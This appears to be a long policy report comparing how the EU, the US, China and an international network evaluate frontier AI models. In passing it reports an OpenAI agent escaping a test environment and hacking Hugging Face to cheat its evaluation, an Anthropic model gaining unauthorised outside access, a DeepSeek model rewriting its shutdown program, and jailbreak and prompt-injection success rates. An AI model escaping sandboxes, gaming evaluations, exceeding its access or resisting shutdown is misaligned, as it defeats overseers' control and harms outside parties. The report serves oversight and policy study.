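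The office also had two incidents to look into. In July an OpenAI agent had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on its own evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), although the answer could decide whether the Act applied.

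Virkkunen disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had first reviewed documents the companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents. The Act's exclusion for development work could matter because OpenAI's agent had been in a test environment.

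By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluations under Article 92, recalls or fines. Four months is a short time for any regulator, and information requests are the proper first step. But these requests test the companies' documentation and the AI Office's ability to assess it. The EU has not yet publicly shown that it can compel access to a frontier model and find something the developer missed.

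### From a suspicion to a fine

Suppose that a hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a model across the EU. The AI Office suspects that the model is much better at breaking into hospital computers than the developer has admitted. A full case could go like this:

1. **Warning.** The Scientific Panel, a whistleblower or an incident report alerts the office. Its staff need enough technical knowledge to tell a plausible warning from a rumour.
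2. **Documents.** Under Article 91 the office asks for the developer's test results. A skilled reader might notice that the developer allowed the model very little computing power on each task, which would make its score misleadingly low. An unskilled reader would see a low score.
3. **Testing.** The office consults the AI Board, and the Commission orders access, stating exactly what it wants and by when. It should ask for a version without safeguards. The testers then have to bring out abilities that the developer may not have found, which is the hardest technical job in the whole procedure.
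4. **Measures.** If the test raises a serious concern, the Commission can require stronger safeguards. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Someone has to test the model again to see whether the fix works.
5. **Defence.** If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, with annexes. The developer's engineers will attack the test method, so the Commission needs experts as well as lawyers to answer them.
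6. **Decision.** The Commission sets the fine, and the developer can go to court.

The dangerous ability would not be an offence in itself. The Commission would have to find, for example, that the developer had negligently failed to assess the risk. With a turnover of $T$, the largest possible fine is

$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03\,T,\ \text{€}15\text{ million})$$

For this developer, 3% of €20 billion is €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million. The 3% limit is the higher of the two when turnover is above €500 million.

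The developer could also refuse to hand over the model. It would face the same maximum fine, and the Commission would need very little technical skill to prove the refusal. Even without strong testers, the Commission can therefore use the law effectively to get access to a model, but the law is much less effective without them once it has access.

### Does the market make up for missing testers?

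Bach and Newman's formula, which multiplies the possible loss by the chance of discovery, helps to show why the lack of testers matters. Suppose the developer in the example would lose €60 million by delaying its launch to fix the problem. Against a maximum fine of €600 million, it has a financial reason to comply only if the chance of being caught and fully fined is above 10%. A weak AI Office could leave that chance at 5%, making the expected fine only €30 million. The threat of a recall would increase the possible loss, but the Commission would need good evidence to order one.

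Supporters of the market argument can point to the Code. Most of the leading developers signed it a year before the Commission could fine anyone, and they joined technical talks with an office that had few testers. Nobody had to prove that a model had a dangerous capability to get this cooperation, because a company that earns billions in Europe doesn't want a bad relationship with its regulator.

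But signing a code that lets a company choose its own evaluators is a fairly small commitment, and signatories get lighter supervision in return. The market argument is also weak for restricted models, as the months of waiting for Mythos showed. A developer can avoid the law by not selling in the EU, and it loses little by doing so if it was not planning to sell the model widely.

An untested power can still influence companies. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and cases against TikTok and Meta followed. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, but by his account the visible start of enforcement led platforms that might have treated the law as a formality to take it more seriously. However, the team enforcing that law had more staff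 and years of experience with competition cases, and it did not have to work out whether a piece of software could help design a weapon.

So far the EU has probably influenced what developers document and disclose more than it has influenced the models themselves. AISI has a better record of finding flaws that companies then fix, while the AI Office can demand an explanation from an unwilling company. Hiring a modest number of excellent testers would probably increase Europe's influence more than raising the maximum fine again, because the possible fines are already large but companies that break the rules are not very likely to be caught.

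### American pressure

Nearly all the companies that the AI Office most needs to supervise are American, and the US government objects to European digital rules. In July 2026, after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's digital competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine under the AI Act would invite the same response.

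Researchers and civil-society groups saw this risk before enforcement began. In an open letter, they urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the system's credibility depended on fines in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". In late November, civil-society groups were still asking EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

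Besides threatening tariffs or other penalties, Washington can block access to the models themselves. If the Commission ordered staff-level access to an American model and the US government then barred foreigners from it, as it did in June, the developer could not obey both. It would almost certainly obey Washington and withdraw the model from Europe. That would keep an untested model off the European market, but European hospitals and companies would lose a product they relied on, and the testers would still not have seen it. Virkkunen has said that Europe cannot rely only on foreign AI for capabilities critical to its security, though she admits that building its own frontier models will take far more money than governments can provide.

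It is too early to say whether American pressure has softened enforcement. The lack of a fine after four months is weak evidence, since the first cases against online platforms took longer. The Commission still sent its requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after Trump's warning. But answering them is a small burden, and the Commission has not yet tried to impose a heavy one on an American company.

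## China: American tests of its models and its own testing system

Most of China's leading models are open-weight, so foreign testers can examine them without legal authority or an invitation. CAISI has published six evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, most of them using downloadable weights. Chinese authorities can prevent a chatbot from being offered to the Chinese public, but they have used this power mainly to control what chatbots say.

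### What CAISI tested

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. The first five reports relied mostly on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

| Published | Chinese models | Main American models compared | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks; capability, cost, security and political content |
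| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 capability benchmarks; political content in four languages |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 capability benchmarks; cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 9 capability benchmarks; security and safeguards |
| July 2026, with AISI | Kimi K3 | The leading closed models | One hacking benchmark and one simulated network attack |

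The sixth report followed on 17 September 2026 and covered the cyber abilities of GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, are both Beijing companies.

In its first report, CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber security. Later results were more uneven, and Chinese models seem to be nearly level on exam questions but well behind on long practical jobs. Kimi K2 Thinking got 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but CAISI gave it only 40.0% on the hacking tasks in Cybench, where GPT-5 got 73.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 90% of a set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but CAISI (2026) estimated its score on difficult capture-the-flag tasks at 32%, against 71% for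 GPT-5.5.

The summer reports covered hacking in more depth. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in part of Google's Chrome browser and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, badly defended company on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders, so a real attack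 would be harder.

The security results changed a great deal within a year. In 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted in their work. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In 2026, none of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models.

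For its first two reports, CAISI tested the models' political content. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and with 7% in English. It showed very little censorship of this kind in Spanish or Arabic. The reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political results.

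Only CAISI's first report came with clear advice, from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who said the findings showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give scores and describe risks but contain no advice to stop using the models.

### Measurement or trade policy?

Lutnick's statement made the first report look like an advertisement for American products. CAISI's mandate covers competition with China as well as security, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the center's aims. The choice of what to publish also favours American companies. NIST's news list for CAISI includes several reports on individual Chinese models but no comparable report on an American one since the joint tests of 2024. American models appear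 as points of comparison, so their weaknesses get much less attention.

Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translates a report on Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the introduction, the translators argue that talk of security threats ultimately serves to lobby the American government to suppress China. They were criticizing the think tank, not CAISI, but the objection also applies to CAISI's work, because the think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release.

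CAISI's numbers look more trustworthy than the speeches about them, because it has published several findings that Washington would not have chosen. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking. Its methods were fair to Chinese models too. It committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's scores, and for mathematics it used the prompt Z.ai recommends, which raised scores by 5 to 10%. An institute that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would have left that prompt out.

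Some choices still affect the results:

- **Comparison models.** CAISI compares Chinese open-weight models mostly with closed American ones. This shows who leads, but a hospital that must run a model on its own computers cannot choose GPT-5.5. For that buyer, an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss is the more useful comparison, and it appeared in the reports of 2025 but not in the main results for V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.
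- **Hosting.** CAISI downloaded V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own cloud servers. It tested GLM-5.2's safeguards without any filters around the model, while the American models kept the filters that ordinary customers get. That is a fair test for a company that would run GLM-5.2 itself. It is less fair to Z.ai's own online service, which may have extra protection.
- **Reproducibility.** Anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests on ExploitBench. Nobody outside can repeat PortBench, CAISI's private software engineering test, or its private tests of hijacking and safeguards. Keeping tests private stops developers from training on the answers, but readers then have to trust CAISI on exactly the tests where Chinese models do worst.

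DeepSeek and Z.ai both rated their models higher than CAISI did. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI, which included private tests, put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI scored it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. Developers tend to choose benchmarks on which their models do well, so CAISI's results are probably a better guide to how the models would handle a customer's unfamiliar work.

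Politicians then use the results for trade policy. A joint report from November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE, the telecoms companies whose equipment spread through American networks before Washington paid to remove it. It recommends building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, and penalizing companies that illicitly extract capabilities from American models. It also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The concern is fair, but CAISI's published work does little to settle it. Although NIST lists hidden backdoors among the things CAISI should look for, the reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 describe no search for them.

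CAISI's reports have not obviously reduced demand for Chinese models. The committee found that American businesses were using Chinese open-weight models widely more than a year after Lutnick's warning. Cheap, capable models apparently attract customers faster than a government test report deters them. The government can influence demand more directly through its own purchases, since CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. But if a bad result kept a model out of federal offices, the influence would come from the government's budget as well as from the test.

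A 72-hour deadline would probably make the reports more political and less useful. CAISI took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish assessing it. The Kimi K3 assessment came out in a week, but it covered only cyber security, and the two institutes called it preliminary. In three days, CAISI could run automated benchmarks but would have little time to check surprising results before politicians quoted them.

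### How far behind are the open models?

Governments want to know how long they have before anyone can download AI abilities that only a few companies have now. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates 4 to 7 months for cyber abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an October 2026 estimate for GLM-5.3 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. CAISI doesn't give a figure in months for cyber security alone, but it found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a gap of about four months.

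These figures look close, but they cover different models and tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives an estimate for general ability.

| Tester and date | Open-weight model | What the tester measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
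| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | About 4 months, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months, from release dates |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

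AISI measures how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models by finding a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks that test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests and because a model that knows how to hack may still get stuck if it plans badly over a long job.

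The headline range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. In the network attack test, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time, so DeepSeek's gap on that test must be more than seven months. But AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them a little.

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score with a method from school examinations, called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance of success is

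$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI estimates the gap in months by comparing the trend of the best Chinese models with that of the best American ones.

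Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag further behind in cyber security than in general ability, while CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 imply the reverse. CAISI includes a private software engineering test on which GLM-5.2 did badly, which may well widen the model's gap in general ability. The dates and models also differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

The best closed models improved suddenly in April 2026. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched models from before the jump, but AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would soon make the same jump. The gap in months between open and closed models can stay small for a while even as the gap in ability becomes very large, as the ExploitBench scores of 21.4% and 57.2% show.

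GLM-5.3 shows how hard the estimates are to combine. If Epoch AI counted back from the model's release in August, it placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February. GLM-5.2 had already reached that level in AISI's short tasks and in CAISI's tests. Yet Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3*, its own description of the model, that the new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for developing attacks. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI's index and the government tests weight skills differently.

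CAISI's own assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with an error of 0.9 points, but its joint report with AISI gave the same model 24%. Small differences in the test set-up probably explain the gap. A government planning for the spread of these abilities would be wise to assume it has about four months, though it may have seven.

### Filing before release in China

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. Providers of these services must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The rules exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

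TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, sets the detailed tests. In February 2024 it published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as content that threatens state power or national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

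Under the 2024 document, a company builds three banks of questions and has to meet a pass rate for each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

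With samples of 300, a model must refuse at least 285 forbidden questions to pass the second test and no more than 15 permitted questions to pass the third. A model that refused every difficult question would therefore pass the second test but fail the third. The permitted questions include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by blocking all political topics.

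The company can run this assessment itself or pay an outside assessor. It then files the results with the regulator's local office. Officials there review the documents and can question the model themselves before the national regulator decides.

A company that fails these tests cannot legally offer its chatbot to the public, a stronger penalty than AISI or CAISI can impose. But they are not very independent as safety tests, because the company writes the questions and often marks the answers. They also focus on what a chatbot says to ordinary users, so the pass rates show little about whether it could help a skilled criminal break into a power station. The 2024 document warns companies about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make weapons, but sets no pass rate for these dangers.

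Chinese rules may also explain why CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking much more censored in Chinese than in English. Moonshot may have trained the model for a test aimed at the Chinese public. If so, American criticism will almost certainly not change this behaviour, because a company that removed the censorship could lose its home market.

### Who tests for severe risks?

China has no public equivalent of AISI, whose large government staff routinely tests unreleased models for severe risks. The nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. This alliance of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, represents Chinese AI safety research abroad. The Shanghai laboratory is a state-backed research institute that also builds its own models. This gives its researchers valuable technical knowledge but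 makes them less clearly independent of the industry than AISI's researchers.

Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, has become an important outside tester. In late November 2026, it reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the program meant to shut it down. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), this happened in 40% of trials without DeepSeek's filters and 12% with them. Hosting matters because people who download the weights don't get the filters.

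About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy on severe risks that refers to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each of these areas, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best downloadable model and with leading closed ones:

- If the model is weaker than the best downloadable one, DeepSeek can release the weights under its normal procedure.
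- If it matches or beats the best downloadable model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must analyse whether it crosses certain red lines, reduce the risks, test it without filters and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people.
- If it reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek can release the weights only if the analysis also shows a margin of safety below critical thresholds.

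DeepSeek also separates the staff who test a model from those who release it. Testing without filters is an improvement, because it resembles how a criminal would use the weights. But the first rule depends on what rivals have already released. If another company had published a model that could help design a biological weapon, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would face only the normal procedure. DeepSeek could reasonably say that its model added little danger, but if a series of companies released models on the same grounds, dangerous tools could become cheaper and easier to obtain. The policy also relies on expert judgement where fixed limits might be clearer, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analyses.

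In August, Z.ai had already held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay.

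The delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but CAISI and the nonprofit SaferAI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes SaferAI's test, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks.

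The Chinese companies' new caution may have causes other than foreign testing. Z.ai delayed its next model in August, after CAISI published its criticism of GLM-5.2 in July. But Z.ai's own staff had noticed that GLM-5.3's hacking skills were growing faster than they expected, and the company may also have feared new rules at home. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent. DeepSeek probably began its 12-page policy well before Concordia AI published its test.

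### What China gains

The filing system gives China control of its home market, because the regulator can decide which chatbots hundreds of millions of people may use. Companies have adapted their models to its demands. They would probably do so even if the tests were mediocre, because the regulator can shut them out of the market. The filing system is therefore good evidence that legal power and market size give a state influence, but only weak evidence that technical skill does.

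China gains less influence abroad from its testing. Its political question banks have little appeal for most foreign governments, though some might welcome a ready-made way to censor chatbots. Its work on severe risks has wider uses, because when Chinese researchers publish risk categories and test methods that foreign experts respect, China can help shape international standards through technical work as well as through its market and its votes.

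Testing could also help China cooperate with rivals. China and the United States would both suffer if criminals used a downloaded model to attack banks or make a disease more dangerous. Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI safety in the autumn of 2026. Open-weight models are a sensible place to start, because experts could compare results on them without handing over a secret product. But American officials might hesitate to share their best hacking tests with China, because a good test also shows what the tester knows how to attack.

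Open weights spare foreign testers the problem AISI faced in September, when Washington could block its access with a request. A Brazilian or Kenyan institute can examine GLM-5.3 in its own language without permission from Z.ai, Beijing or the White House. It still needs skilled people and a lot of computing power. It also usually gets the model at the same time as criminals do, too late for the developer to fix a flaw before launch.

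DeepSeek's new policy may reduce this access. If DeepSeek decides that its best models are too dangerous to publish, it can still offer them online with filters, but foreign testers will then need its permission to examine them without the filters. This would reduce the risk of the weights being misused, but it would also make it harder for Britain and other countries without legal power over DeepSeek to check how dangerous its best models are.

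## Joint tests by the international network and the role of smaller states

Most governments have no frontier developer at home and no testing team as large as AISI's. The Network lets some of them pool their work, and its members have published three joint tests since 2024. These tests are good evidence of how closely institutes' results agree when they test the same model, and of what a small state gains by being good at testing.

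### From Seoul to San Diego

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) set four priorities: research on risks, common practices for testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting results, and help for countries at all levels of development to take part. It qualified each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share a result or a model.

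In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on measurement, which has to keep pace with the technology. The new name omits the word "safety", as the trade publication MLex noted in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

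The network's new name can look like a retreat from safety. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year. In 2024 the members wrote about minimising harm, but their later documents focus more on trust and AI adoption. The members also seem to have stopped testing together. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for joint exercises up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025.

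A kinder interpretation is that the new name describes what the Network had always done. Even in 2024, its members said their first joint test was about methods, not whether a model was safe. A neutral name may also have helped keep the United States involved. The Americans helped lead the first exercise but took no part in the third. After the renaming, they published the members' areas of agreement in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

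The kinder interpretation fits the early work well but the 2026 work less well. In 2025 the members tested safeguards, fraud and hacking. Their main publication of 2026 leaves out both safeguards and AI agents.

### Three exercises

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | The model and the questions; each institute chose its own prompts and settings |
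| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking (Mistral Large only) | Singapore, Japan and Australia for languages; UK for hacking | Prompts, settings and grading guide |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed agents for fraud and data leaks; two unnamed open models for hacking | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages; hacking | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | Tasks and graders for fraud and leaks; starting settings for hacking |

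The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the 2024 pilot, which used easy public tests because the aim was to compare the testers. On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US measured 96.4% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%.

The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of answers and to the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The test set-up had therefore caused more than six in ten of the mistakes in Singapore's first result.

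On the reading test, the scores differed because the institutes had deliberately used different prompts:

- The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3.
- Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples, and it scored 77.5.
- The US gave detailed instructions, which it had spent time improving, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The model scored 82.7.

The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a user might get without much effort. None of the scores is wrong, but a government that received only the 73.3 might think the model much weaker than a government that received only the 82.7 would.

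The members controlled much more of the testing in the February 2025 exercise. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on one platform. A separate AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who knew the language graded it too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions worked 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

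The AI judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15.0%. Often the model began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Some of these differences come from law and culture, and better software would not remove them. Canada's graders assessed the Cantonese answers according to the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer made sense. If something is a crime in one country and legal in another, the two governments can correctly grade the same answer differently.

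The hacking tests were simpler to compare. The UK ran them all, using Japanese and Korean translations supplied by those countries' institutes. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing on prompts beforehand saved time the teams might otherwise have spent reconciling their results.

### Agents are harder to grade

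The third exercise gave agents 156 tasks in each language. In one type of task, an agent had to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password. To pass, it had to leave out the password or ask the user what to do. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the stronger agent and 23% for the weaker one. The AI judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

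A high pass rate did not always mean that an agent was safe. The weaker agent scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. Canada's team found that the agent's tools failed more often in Farsi, so it was probably less able to carry out harmful instructions rather than more careful. A government that saw only the pass rates could wrongly conclude that the agent was more careful in Farsi. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

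In the hacking tests, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia started with the same settings and then changed one at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made little difference overall, but making the answers more random lowered one model's score. Seah and colleagues call that model Model E in their analysis but Model F in their closing summary, apparently a reporting error.

Doubling the text that the models could process on each task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), hardly helped either. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and higher limits did matter in AISI's later tests. Governments therefore need to keep checking their shared test settings as models improve.

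Some attempts failed because of faults in the test environment. Searches of the test records found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A government that missed such errors could underestimate a model's ability to help hackers.

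### One set of answers, two scores

Japan's results from February 2025 show what can happen when only the grader changes. The two models each answered the same 400 prompts in Japanese, and the AI judge and the human graders assessed the same answers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to the AI judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers, according to human graders | 81 | 30 |
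| Share acceptable, according to the AI judge | 89.75% | 97.25% |
| Share acceptable, according to human graders | 79.75% | 92.5% |

Suppose two governments agreed that a chatbot must give acceptable answers at least 85% of the time. Model 1 would pass easily if one government used the AI judge, but fail if the other used human graders. The governments could argue for months about whose test was stricter, even though they had used the same prompts and graded the same answers.

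A fixed correction could not make the AI judge's scores accurate, because the judge overrated Model 1 by 10 percentage points but Model 2 by less than 5. Its scores for the two models were also closer together than the human graders' scores.

The AI judge erred only by being too lenient. It missed 40 of Model 1's 81 unacceptable answers but never rejected an answer that the human graders accepted, so a government could treat its score as the best case. But the graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them reluctant to disagree. For the July exercise, Singapore kept the judge's verdicts off the graders' main sheet.

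The three institutes in the pilot discovered the fault in Singapore's mathematics result only because they exchanged code and full records. Governments that exchange only final scores, or give a foreign score legal force, could not find such a fault.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members set out eight areas of agreement and five open questions in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They turned some of this into detailed guidance in July, when they met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which takes its abbreviation from the Network's new name, is for outside testers who use existing tests and score them automatically. Its main recommendations are specific enough to be useful:

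- **Scoring.** Testers should always grade different models in the same way. They can vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out the best each model can do.
- **Practice questions.** As a starting point, testers can use 70% to 80% of the questions to improve their prompts and keep 20% to 30% for the final test.
- **AI judges.** Testers should check the judge against people on a representative sample.
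- **Records.** Testers should keep every answer and note the model's version, its provider and all the settings.
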